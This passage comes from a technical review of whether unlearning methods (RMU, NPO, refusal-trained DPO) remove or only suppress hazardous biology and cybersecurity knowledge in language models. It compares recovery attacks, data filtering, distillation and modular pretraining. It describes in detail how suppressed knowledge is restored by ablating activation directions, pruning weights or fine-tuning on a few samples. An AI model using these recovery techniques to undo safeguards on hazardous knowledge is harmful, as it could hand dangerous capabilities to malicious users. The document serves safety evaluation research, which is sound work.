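Li and colleagues first used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the letter of the correct answer from a model's activations. They trained the probes on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half, at every layer of the unlearned Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. The probes did only slightly better than guessing. Li and colleagues concluded that CUT changes the model enough to prevent recall, rather than just masking the knowledge. The automated prompt search described earlier also failed against the unlearned Yi-34B, even after more than seven hours on a powerful AI chip.

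The probe result doesn't show that the knowledge is gone from the model's weights, because a probe only measures activations, the intermediate results the model computes as it processes a question. CUT and RMU disrupt activations in the early layers, so the later layers can't compute an answer and the probe can't detect one. The later layers' weights could still contain the knowledge needed to answer. In Zephyr-7B, RMU leaves 29 of the 32 layers unchanged.

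The failed search is also weak evidence. Łucki and colleagues point out that the noise RMU adds to the activations disrupts the standard search too, which can make a model look safer than it is. They adapted the search to unlearned models, and the adversarial prompts it found raised the scores of RMU, NPO and a refusal baseline, though by less than fine-tuning did.

The original work on RMU reported one recovery, in which fine-tuning on the whole forget set brought the hazardous knowledge back. But the forget set consists of papers containing this knowledge, so the model may have learned it again from them.

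### Removing RMU's noise

A better test would restore the knowledge without showing the model any biology. Arditi and Chughtai came close to this in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. They ran the original Zephyr-7B and the RMU version on the same hazardous prompts and compared the activations. The activations began to differ sharply at the layer where RMU's loss applies, and the RMU model's suddenly became much larger. They took the average difference between the models as the "junk" direction and removed it from the RMU model's activations.

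This recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. The model also wrote coherent text about hazardous topics again, although its answers still differed from the original model's. Arditi and Chughtai suspected that RMU had repurposed some neurons to produce junk, so that clearing the junk didn't restore the neurons' original function. Their attempts to check this were inconclusive.

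The result seems to hold for at least one other model. A write-up on the personal site duahaulaplanh reports that removing one direction from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, recovered 74.2% of the gap in biology and 65.8% in cybersecurity.

The direction comes partly from the original model, which knows the answers, but it is an average over many prompts and so is unlikely to carry the answers to more than a thousand questions. Łucki and colleagues later got a similar result using directions computed from the RMU model alone, which raised its biology score from 29.9% to 54.6%, closing 72% of the gap.

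These experiments show that RMU suppresses much of the knowledge, but they include no refusal-trained model, so they don't show whether RMU does better than refusal training.

### The same tests on a refusal baseline

Łucki and colleagues made the missing comparison by running the same recovery tests on the RMU, NPO and DPO versions of Zephyr-7B described earlier. They trained the DPO baseline to refuse questions on the WMDP topics, rather than harmful requests in general, so that it would cover the same topics as the unlearned models.

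The three models start from slightly different scores, so the share of the gap recovered is easier to compare than the raw accuracy:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy after the recovery test} - \text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after unlearning}}$$

The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% in biology and the RMU model scored 29.9%, a gap of 34.5 points. Fine-tuning on five samples from the forget set raised the RMU model to 62.4%, a gain of 32.5 points, or 94% of the gap. This percentage can exceed 100% if the model ends up above its original score.

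The table gives the accuracy in biology after each test, with the share of the gap recovered in brackets.

| | RMU | NPO | DPO with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any recovery test | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget samples | 62.4 (94%) | 47.4 (51%) | 57.3 (81%) |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain samples | 61.6 (92%) | 52.7 (66%) | 57.0 (80%) |
| Removing activation directions | 64.7 (101%) | 45.1 (45%) | 50.7 (62%) |
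| Removing selected weights | 54.0 (70%) | 40.4 (31%) | 50.4 (62%) |
| Reading answers off intermediate layers | 31.8 (6%) | 38.6 (26%) | 48.2 (56%) |

With 1,273 questions, chance alone could move each share by about five percentage points. Most differences between the methods are much larger. However, each method has only one trained model, and another training run might give different results.

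After fine-tuning on five samples, the RMU model answered about 410 more questions correctly and the DPO model about 370 more. Five samples can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of this knowledge must have been in the weights already.

The ten retain samples are still better evidence, because they come from general biology and should contain none of the tested knowledge. They changed MMLU scores by less than two points, so the gains don't come from the models improving in general. With 1,000 retain samples, all three models recovered completely. This suggests that none of the methods had removed much of what WMDP tests, though 1,000 samples of general biology might also teach the model something useful. A matching run on the original Zephyr-7B would show how much, but the results don't include one.

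The RMU model was fine-tuned on ordinary text, while the NPO and DPO models were fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. This difference doesn't affect the comparison between NPO and DPO, but it complicates comparing either with RMU. It may also help explain why the DPO model recovered so quickly. If its original training had taught it to scramble its choices on four-option technical questions, a few properly answered examples could undo that.

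Removing weights is a useful test because it can hardly add knowledge to a model. Łucki and colleagues removed weights that mattered for the forget set but not for general ability. Removing 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model, 2.0% in the NPO model and 2.4% in the DPO model raised each model's score by at least ten points. All three models therefore still contained some of the knowledge, and a small part of each network was suppressing it.

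### Where each method blocks the answer

RMU and DPO switch order in the last row of the table. The calculation that turns a model's final activations into token probabilities also works, roughly, on the activations of earlier layers. Łucki and colleagues applied it to every layer and recorded which of the letters A to D had the highest probability. In the original model, the correct answer was readable by layer 19. The DPO model's accuracy reached 48.2% at its best layer, well above the 27.9% it normally scores, while the RMU model's accuracy stayed close to chance at every layer.

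The paper's text gives 56% for the DPO model, but the right figure is probably 48.2%, which appears in the main results table. The version of the test with chat markers gave 50.7%. In the paper's tables, the DPO model scores 56.1% only after activation directions are removed, so the 56% may have come from there.

The simplest explanation is that the DPO model still works out many of the answers in its middle layers, and its later layers then override them. RMU blocks the process earlier, before the model has an answer. This difference fits the near-chance probe results that Li and colleagues reported, but it doesn't make RMU's block any harder to remove, since removing directions at the three layers that RMU had trained was enough to restore the RMU model's full score.

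NPO and DPO are more alike in this respect. When Łucki and colleagues removed the direction at a single layer, neither model scored above about 38%. They had to intervene at every layer to get the results in the table, which suggests that both methods spread their changes through the network. This may be because both losses, unlike RMU's, push down the probability of the true answer.

### Is unlearning the same as safety training?

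Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods are "not different from safety training", meaning standard refusal training. They argue that both mainly hide knowledge and that similar techniques undo both.

If anything, this conclusion is too generous to RMU. The RMU model recovered a larger share of the gap than the refusal baseline in every test except reading answers from the layers. Someone who could alter the weights or activations would have found the refusal baseline harder to undo than RMU.

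NPO, by contrast, allowed less recovery than the DPO refusal baseline in every row of the table, and Łucki and colleagues say that it "shows signs of deep unlearning". They add that it damages general ability more. This is true compared with RMU, since NPO lowered MMLU scores by six points and RMU by only one. But DPO lowered them by eight, so general damage can't easily explain why less knowledge came back after NPO than after DPO.

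NPO may have been more difficult to undo than the DPO refusal baseline because it was trained more intensively. For biology, Łucki and colleagues trained NPO with ten times DPO's learning rate, and for three passes through the data instead of two. They chose the best settings they could find for each method, which is a fair way to compare finished models but doesn't show that NPO's loss caused the difference. DPO might have been just as difficult to undo if it had been trained as intensively.

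The size of NPO's advantage also depends on how the test is done. When Łucki and colleagues tried other ways of computing the directions to remove, the best result rose to 49.4% for NPO and 56.1% for DPO, or 57% and 77% of the gap, compared with 45% and 62% in the table. Removing directions also lowered the NPO model's MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%, so the procedure may have damaged some of the knowledge it was meant to reveal.

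With chat markers around the questions, five forget samples recovered 90% of the gap for RMU, 92% for DPO (refusal training) and 49% for NPO. In this setting, RMU and refusal training are about equally easy to reverse, while NPO is still much harder to reverse.

In cybersecurity, NPO's advantage in the fine-tuning test disappears:

| Cybersecurity | RMU | NPO | DPO with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
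| Before any recovery test | 27.7 | 32.7 | 33.5 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget samples | 41.7 (94%) | 40.0 (74%) | 40.0 (71%) |
| Removing selected weights | 41.8 (95%) | 33.1 (4%) | 33.6 (1%) |
| Reading answers off intermediate layers | 30.0 (15%) | 29.6 (none) | 39.2 (63%) |

The original model scored only 42.6% here, and NPO and DPO each lowered that by less than ten points. A one-point change in accuracy therefore shifts the share of lost accuracy recovered by about ten percentage points, so the difference between 74% and 71% is not meaningful. The knowledge hidden by RMU again comes back almost completely. Hidden knowledge is again detectable in the middle layers after DPO, but not after NPO.

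The baseline's DPO loss also penalised the correct letter, so some of the baseline's resistance to recovery may come from that penalty and not from the refusals. A fourth column for a model trained only to say "I don't know" would have helped separate the two effects. The results show that DPO with refusals hides knowledge better than RMU, but they don't show that "I don't know" training alone would.

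NPO's low scores may also partly reflect damage to the way the model answers. In an experiment in *Leak@k* (2025), the WMDP biology questions had a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The original model picked it 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. NPO's loss contains no refusals, so the model probably preferred this option because training had made the wording of biology answers very unlikely and left this sentence alone. The NPO model also often wrote gibberish. Such a model could resist recovery because it has lost the facts or because it has trouble expressing any answer to a biology question.

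### Fine-tuning on school arithmetic

The informal 2026 study that looked for a refusal direction in six unlearned models also tested how easily the knowledge came back. All six were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained and released. The author fine-tuned each one on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems unrelated to virology. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology.

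| | WMDP before | WMDP after | Share recovered | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 92% | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 61% | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 48% | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 37% | 54.7 | 57.1 |
| IDK+AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 14% | 47.3 | 41.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 | 54.1 | 59% | 24.9 | 54.7 |

RMU's 92% is the clearest result. Arithmetic problems can't have taught the model biology, and its MMLU score fell slightly, so general improvement doesn't explain the gain. RMU recovered about as much here as on Zephyr-7B.

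The result for gradient difference is impossible to interpret because that model scored at the level of guessing on MMLU before the fine-tuning and gained 30 points from it. The arithmetic training evidently restored the model's general abilities, and WMDP accuracy rose with them.

IDK+AP is the only method in the table that trains the model to say it doesn't know, and it recovered least. This may not mean that "I don't know" training hides knowledge better than unlearning does, because the IDK+AP model scored only 47.3% on MMLU, 15 points below the RMU model, and fine-tuning lowered this to 41.1%. A model that has become so much worse at multiple-choice exams may be unable to show knowledge it still has. It is also a strange example of a refusal-trained model, since it refused none of a standard set of harmful requests, while the original Llama-3 refused 98% of them.

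ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU include extra training meant to make unlearning last through later fine-tuning, and both recovered less hidden knowledge than the versions without it. However, this test may have been easy for them. Fan and colleagues used GSM8K itself for the extra training in a closely related method, NPO+IRM. If the developers of the ILU models did the same, the study tested those models on the kind of fine-tuning they were trained to withstand.

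The author also repeated the experiment in which Arditi and Chughtai removed a direction from the activations. Removing it recovered 57% of the gap for RMU, 61% for ILU-RMU, 64% for NPO and 19% for IDK+AP. Removing random directions had no comparable effect. Unlike on Zephyr-7B, NPO was no more resistant than RMU. However, its 64% is the best of 16 configurations the author tried, and the NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the question.

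### Correct letters with bad reasons

All these shares count correct letters, but a model can pick the correct letter without being able to use the knowledge. In the six-model study, the RMU and ILU-RMU models therefore wrote out answers to questions that they got right only after a direction was removed. The reasoning supported the correct option in 40% of the RMU answers and 47% of the ILU-RMU answers. In the rest, the text contradicted the chosen option, didn't support it or was incoherent.

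Some of this was a problem with the models rather than the recovery. On questions they had answered correctly all along, the reasoning was sound in only 63% of cases for RMU and 60% for ILU-RMU. The original Llama-3 contradicted itself about 7% of the time. The samples were small, so the percentages are rough, but the recovered answer letters clearly overstate how much usable knowledge came back. This matters for safety, since somebody planning an attack needs a correct explanation and not a letter. It matters less for whether the facts are still in the weights, because a model with no trace of them would be unlikely to choose the right letter so often.

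The study also tested whether ordinary refusal was hiding the knowledge. In ILU-RMU, the one model with a clean refusal direction, removing that direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero, but WMDP accuracy didn't rise. The result rules out a gain of more than 1.4 points with 95% confidence.

In that model, then, unlearning works through a different mechanism from refusal. But fine-tuning the same model on arithmetic recovered 61% of the gap, so the knowledge was still there. An evaluator who only removed the refusal direction would have seen no change and wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

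### Relearning and unrelated training

Fan and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge from all twelve of their unlearned Llama-3 models by fine-tuning each one in two ways. Relearning used up to 400 samples from the forget set, while unrelated fine-tuning used up to 8,000 samples of arithmetic, film-review or sentence-comparison tasks. Both brought back some of the knowledge, but relearning brought back more with far fewer samples.

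The families' ranking by resistance depended on the type of fine-tuning. Among methods without special protection against recovery, the divergence-driven ones (gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO) generally resisted relearning better than ELM, DPO and the representation-based methods. This agrees with the biology results on Zephyr-7B, where NPO resisted better than RMU and DPO. Under unrelated fine-tuning, the divergence-driven methods were less resistant than the representation-based ones, and NPO did worse than RMU in forced choice. DPO was the most resistant refusal method under unrelated fine-tuning, but not consistently under relearning.

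These rankings use the score after fine-tuning, which puts refusal methods at a disadvantage. Refusal training had lowered forced-choice accuracy less than unlearning had, so a refusal-trained model could score high even if fine-tuning had recovered little. Ranking methods by the share of lost accuracy that fine-tuning recovered would correct for this.

Another problem with relearning is that the forget set contains relevant biology, so with 400 samples it is hard to tell how much knowledge the model recovered and how much it learned again. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some recovery tests add substantial new information to the model, which makes the results hard to trust. This concern applies less to training on five samples and hardly at all to training on arithmetic.

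This concern partly applies to *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which found that training on a small amount of loosely related text can reverse unlearning. For example, training on public medical articles led an unlearned model to produce harmful output. Medical articles overlap with hazardous biology more than arithmetic does, but a real user would also have access to them.

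Tests avoid most of this difficulty if knowing some of the facts doesn't help a model guess the others. In *Project Write Up*, a small experiment on TOFU, teaching a model about two of the authors it had forgotten also brought back facts about the others, whether the unlearning method was NPO or RMU. The same training didn't produce those facts in a model that had never learned them.

The results for unrelated fine-tuning conflict more seriously. Fan and colleagues found RMU more resistant than NPO, while the six-model study found that fine-tuning on arithmetic recovered 92% of the gap for RMU and 48% for NPO. Both used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GSM8K. The results may conflict because the RMU models differed. The six-model study used one released by Scale AI, while Fan and colleagues took the configuration for theirs from an earlier study. The amount of fine-tuning may have differed too. A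 result for one RMU model may not hold for another, and the same is probably true of refusal baselines.

Training designed to resist recovery made a more consistent difference. Fan and colleagues found that NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM and TAR resisted recovery better than the methods they were based on, under both kinds of fine-tuning, but RMU+LAT did not. However, the TAR model did much worse than the RMU model on tasks that required written answers.

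Fan and colleagues also compressed the models by rounding their weights to 4 bits. Rounding changes every weight slightly but adds no information, so any forgotten material that reappears must have been there already. None reappeared on WMDP. NPO's score stayed at 28%, RMU's went from 27% to 26%, and the refusal methods lost general ability without regaining the hazardous knowledge. In a test with copyrighted books, however, rounding raised an NPO model's score on the forgotten content from 2.1 to 30.3. NPO had therefore suppressed the books, although rounding gave no evidence that it had done the same with biology.

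### Old and small models

These comparisons use small, older models. Zephyr-7B dates from 2023 and Llama-3-8B from 2024, and both were far from the strongest models at the time. The larger Yi-34B, also from 2023, appears only in the probes and prompt search by Li and colleagues, who didn't train a refusal baseline.

Researchers keep using these models partly because earlier results exist for them. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) uses Zephyr-7B for its WMDP test so it can reuse other methods' scores from the original WMDP paper. As late as November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* compared its method with RMU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Yi-34B-Chat. Using the same models saves computing time and keeps results comparable, but developers learn little from it about the models they now sell.

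*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* provides some evidence from a newer model, Google's Gemma 3. Switching off a single internal feature associated with French stopped the model from writing the language but not from understanding it. This is another case of suppression that looks like removal from the outside, though it involved a language rather than hazardous facts, and switching off one feature is a much cruder intervention than RMU or NPO.

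Removal could be harder in a larger model, because it might store each fact in more places, or easier, because it might separate hazardous topics from ordinary biology more cleanly. The most direct test would be to repeat the Zephyr-7B comparison on a current open-weight model, with a plain IDK model and a DPO model trained as hard as the NPO model.

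## How does a model that never learned the material behave?

The opposite control to a refusal baseline is a model that never had the knowledge. TOFU's retrained reference model serves as this control for invented authors. For hazardous biology, the control requires pretraining two models that differ only in whether their training data included the dangerous documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained and released such models in *Deep Ignorance*.

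### Pretraining without the dangerous documents

O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract technical terms from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set and build a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Their strong filter deletes every document that contains two or more of these terms. It removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% from a shorter final stage on higher-quality text. Their weak filter differs only in the final stage, where a small classifier checks the flagged documents and restores the harmless ones, which lowers the share removed there to about 5%. In a test on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of what it flagged was relevant, so the strong filter also deletes a good deal of ordinary biology.

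They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

The answer options in WMDP's biology questions contain hints that help a model answer correctly without knowing the material. Always picking the longest option gets 46% of the questions right. Three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues scored these 405 separately from the other 868. They also made a cloze version of 1,076 of the questions, in which the model never sees the options together. The evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, corrects for length, and takes the most probable one as the model's answer.

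| Accuracy (%) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| The 405 questions with obvious hints | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| Cloze version | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |

Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The average score on MMLU and three tests of reading and common sense was 56.1% without a filter, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one.

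### Why 25% can be the wrong target

The filtered models still answer about 40% of the full WMDP biology set correctly, which is less than halfway down from the unfiltered model's score to chance. By the usual standard, this would count as failed unlearning, even though these models are the closest available approximation to models that never learned the material.

Much of the extra 15 points probably comes from comparing the options, because the strongly filtered model falls to chance on the cloze version, where it can't compare them. Some of the rest may come from general biology left in the training data or from documents the filter missed. Further training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models by about two points each, so practice with the format doesn't explain the extra points.

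A failed experiment supports the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the forget papers with false content and mixed the results into the final stage of training. They hoped this would lower the scores further, but scores rose on several tests. The false papers can't have taught the model the correct facts if the rewriting worked, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that familiarity with the subject's vocabulary made the hints easier to exploit.

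A better measure of forgetting would use the filtered model's score in place of 25%:

$$\frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy of the filtered model}}$$

A value of 1 means that unlearning lowered the model's accuracy as much as never reading the papers would have. If the unfiltered model scored 30% on the full set after unlearning, the value would be 22.8/12.9, or about 1.8. The extra loss suggests that the method also damaged the model's ability to handle the questions, not that it removed more knowledge.

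Unlearning may well have overshot in Zephyr-7B, which scored between 28% and 30% after RMU, NPO and DPO. Zephyr is a different model with no filtered twin, so its correct target is unknown. But somebody who knew no biology could get 46% by choosing the longest option, and it would be odd if a model that never learned the material scored so much lower. Yoon and colleagues give the general rule that unlearning should not suppress a capability the reference model has. A developer concerned only with safety may not mind the overshoot, but it means that a score of 25% is weaker evidence of removal than it looks, and that a score of 40% doesn't prove failure.

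Chance is sometimes the right target for an unlearned model's score. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medicine out of the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered models scored roughly at chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The target depends on the test and the filter, so it has to be measured.

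### What ignorance looks like in writing

Rathi and Radford also asked their filtered models common health questions. Some of these models were trained on documents from which a filter had removed only individual words and phrases. They answered correctly at most a tenth as often as an unfiltered model. Some answers were fluent but false, like those of TOFU's retrained reference. Others were irrelevant or repetitive. One called bone cysts a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria".

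Broken text after unlearning therefore doesn't always mean the method went wrong. TOFU's reference model lacks a few facts about a few people but was trained on plenty of similar biographies, so it can produce a plausible one. A model trained without the vocabulary of a whole field has much less relevant text to base an answer on. Still, these were small models, and their answers to ordinary requests showed no major decline. NPO's gibberish, by contrast, came with a collapse in arithmetic and instruction-following, which a lack of biology knowledge wouldn't explain.

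### Fine-tuning a model with nothing to recover

The recovery tests on unlearned models did not show how much of the gain came from the tests themselves. A filtered model can help answer this because it has little hidden knowledge to recover.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, and the models' WMDP performance didn't change. They also fine-tuned unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a method similar to RMU that also disrupts the activations on hazardous text, on the same Wikipedia text. That protection quickly stopped working, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

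O'Brien and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on the forget papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much of this training as existing post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on these papers partly teaches the material, so no model could resist it forever. The researchers accept that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms; each run took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They think collecting good training documents would be harder for a malicious actor than running the training.

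One test did raise the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, by using 32 held-out questions to adjust the models' internal activations directly. The cloze scores didn't rise in the same way, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the gain came from general tricks for multiple-choice questions. Without a filtered model, a researcher would probably have read the gain as recovered knowledge. Such tricks might also explain some of the points that Łucki and colleagues recovered from Zephyr-7B, though they could hardly explain the gains of 30 points or more.

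Circuit breaking isn't one of the main methods compared so far, but two later studies ran the same comparison with RMU. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. The RMU model needed 50 steps of fine-tuning on biology articles to return to the unfiltered model's loss on biology. A model trained without the biology articles needed 325 steps, and also leaving out medicine, chemistry and earth science raised that to 350.

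Rathi and Radford got a less uniform result with models of 1.8 billion parameters. Their RMU model needed a thirteenth as many tokens as the model whose filter had removed individual medical words, but two thirds as many as the model whose filter had removed whole documents. The most likely reason for the smaller gap is that the document filter had let a lot of medicine through, so that model already knew some medicine.

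None of these comparisons includes a refusal-trained model. Such a model would probably relearn the material faster than a filtered one, given how quickly the DPO baseline on Zephyr-7B recovered.

A model can be much harder to teach than one that simply never saw the material. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined ordinary pretraining on a filtered corpus with gradient ascent intended to suppress medical knowledge. At 1 billion weights, the resulting model needed over 20 times as many medical tokens as a merely filtered one to reach an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. When a method produces slower relearning than filtering does, it has made the material harder to learn, which is useful for safety but is not the same as the knowledge being absent.

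### Supplying the information in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also used a language model to write 1,000 new questions based on abstracts from the forget papers. They asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models lacked the facts, but they did well when they could read them in the prompt.

Models with circuit breaking often failed even when the prompt contained the answer. This is useful in a safeguard, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining the two methods for this reason. But it is also evidence against the claim that circuit breaking removes knowledge, because a model that had only lost some facts should be able to use them when the prompt supplies them. After fine-tuning on the forget papers, none of the models, including those with both protections, any longer resisted questions that came with the abstract.

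How much this weakness of filtering matters depends on how easy the information is to find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who could give the model a search tool could also use the tool directly.

### The same outputs from different weights

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an unlearned model would have lost the knowledge if its answers exactly matched the retrained reference's.

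They pretrained a small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone to serve as the retrained reference for Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. Real unlearning methods have no such reference to copy, so the experiment tests output-matching under the most favorable conditions. For comparison, they also trained a randomly initialized model to copy the same outputs.

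All three models behaved almost identically before this test. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned each on Korean for 500 steps, tried ten learning rates and kept the fastest result at each point in training. The model that had once known Korean relearned it quickly. The fresh copy learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger model that was meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

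A toy model shows how this is possible. Let a model compute its output as

$$f(x) = a \cdot b \cdot x$$

where a and b are its two weights. One copy has a = 0 and b = 5, and another has a = 0 and b = 0.1. Both output 0 for every x, so no question could distinguish them. Now train both to output something else. A training step changes a in proportion to b, and the output then changes in proportion to b times the change in a. The output of the copy with b = 5 therefore moves $(5/0.1)^2$, or 2,500, times as far in the first step. The weight b is like the knowledge of Korean left in the bilingual model: it has no effect on the output while a is zero, but it is ready for use as soon as training changes a.

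This limits what any behavioural score can establish, including TOFU's forget quality. Outputs that clearly differ from the reference's show that the model isn't equivalent to the reference, but if they match, the weights may still differ in a way that only a recovery test would detect. Lee and colleagues used models with 100 and 300 million weights, and Korean is a broad skill rather than a list of facts. These limitations don't seem to threaten the conclusion, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that matching outputs don't guarantee removal.

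### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

The fresh copy suggests a way to make unlearning more durable. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues made models unlearn either Korean or multiplication and division, using gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt, which makes the model's predictions on the forget set as even as possible. They then distilled each unlearned model into one with random weights. The new models relearned the material much more slowly than the unlearned models they were distilled from, in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

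This works because the new model learns only from the old one's outputs, so it doesn't pick up knowledge that those outputs don't show. But the unlearning has to hide the knowledge well. RMU gave the weakest result in arithmetic, where it had left 6.8% accuracy on the operations to forget and only 62% on those to keep, compared with 1.3% and 80% for MaxEnt.

Lee and colleagues didn't distil a refusal-trained model. Plain IDK training might do badly under distillation, because a new model could relearn that Basil's father is a florist by copying the old model's predictions partway through a sentence about him.

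Distilling into random weights costs about as much as pretraining, so Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the model starts from scratch. A larger α slowed relearning but meant the repair took more compute. At UNDO's strongest, its models resisted relearning as well as models retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the compute that retraining used.

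UNDO's results on WMDP were more modest. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B with α = 0.25 and no noise, which shrinks every weight by a quarter. This slowed relearning in biology and cybersecurity but lowered MMLU by almost five points, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the modest results to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

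### Keeping the knowledge in removable weights

Several newer methods let the model learn the dangerous material but confine it to weights that the developer can delete. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology. Text labelled as biology updated only these weights, which they set to zero after training. The resulting model needed 350 steps to relearn biology, the same as the strictly filtered model. This is perhaps the clearest case of removal after learning. However, training took about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance, and the model was too small for a meaningful WMDP score.

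In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a module switched off, the model had nearly the same losses as one trained without that subject, and it resisted a small amount of fine-tuning about as well. The same test mostly reversed the effect of MaxEnt. The results held for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights.

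Modules also worked better than filtering when some labels were missing. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, the filtered model predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while the modular model did only as well as one 60% of the way through. What the model learns from unlabelled virology text seems to collect in the virology module once that module has begun to specialise.

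This is useful for testing unlearning because one training run produces both a model with the knowledge and a near equivalent without it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a related method for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The method moves hazardous knowledge the model already has into new sub-networks and keeps the shared weights frozen, so it wouldn't require pretraining from scratch.

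### The cost and the boundary

O'Brien and colleagues had a $476,000 computing contract for their pretraining runs, and each model took about five days to train on 128 high-end chips. Their unfiltered model still scored lower than Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions. Repeating these runs at the scale of a leading commercial model would cost far more. Yoon and colleagues suggest a smaller retraining study instead, but its score may not hold for the larger model. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow, as did Roland and colleagues.

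The filter's boundary matters at least as much as model size. Rathi and Radford's largest word-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The fraction was about one thirtieth for their document filter. Both models count as never having learned medicine, but they would set very different targets for an unlearning method.

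Filtering also seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as writing abusive text doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

The effect of filtering is also hard to measure without a comparable model trained on unfiltered data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on such genomes and improved some of the abilities the filter was meant to limit. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so it's unclear how much of the filter's effect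 the fine-tuning undid.

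## Which measurements tell missing knowledge from a withheld answer?

A measurement can distinguish missing knowledge from a withheld answer only if the two should produce different results. The table gives the expected results for a refusal-trained model, a model in which RMU or NPO has suppressed the knowledge without removing it, and a model that never learned it. It lists the measurements roughly from weakest to strongest.

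| Measurement | Refusal-trained model | Model suppressed by RMU or NPO | Never-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open answers | Refusals | Gibberish or fluent wrong answers | Usually fluent wrong answers |
| Forced choice, refusal disallowed | Well above guessing | Often close to guessing | Guessing, plus what hints and general knowledge add |
| Likelihood of the true answer | Still higher than for false answers, though less so after DPO | No clear preference, or the true answer pushed below false ones | Little preference either way |
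| Readout from hidden layers | Answer readable in the middle layers | Little or nothing after RMU, sometimes part of it after NPO | Only hints and general knowledge |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated data | Much of the lost accuracy returns | Much of it often returns | Almost no change |
| Fine-tuning on other facts from the same topic | Most of it returns | Most of it returns | Only what practice with the format adds |
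| Relearning speed | Faster than the never-trained model | Faster, unless training has made relearning slow | Sets the standard |

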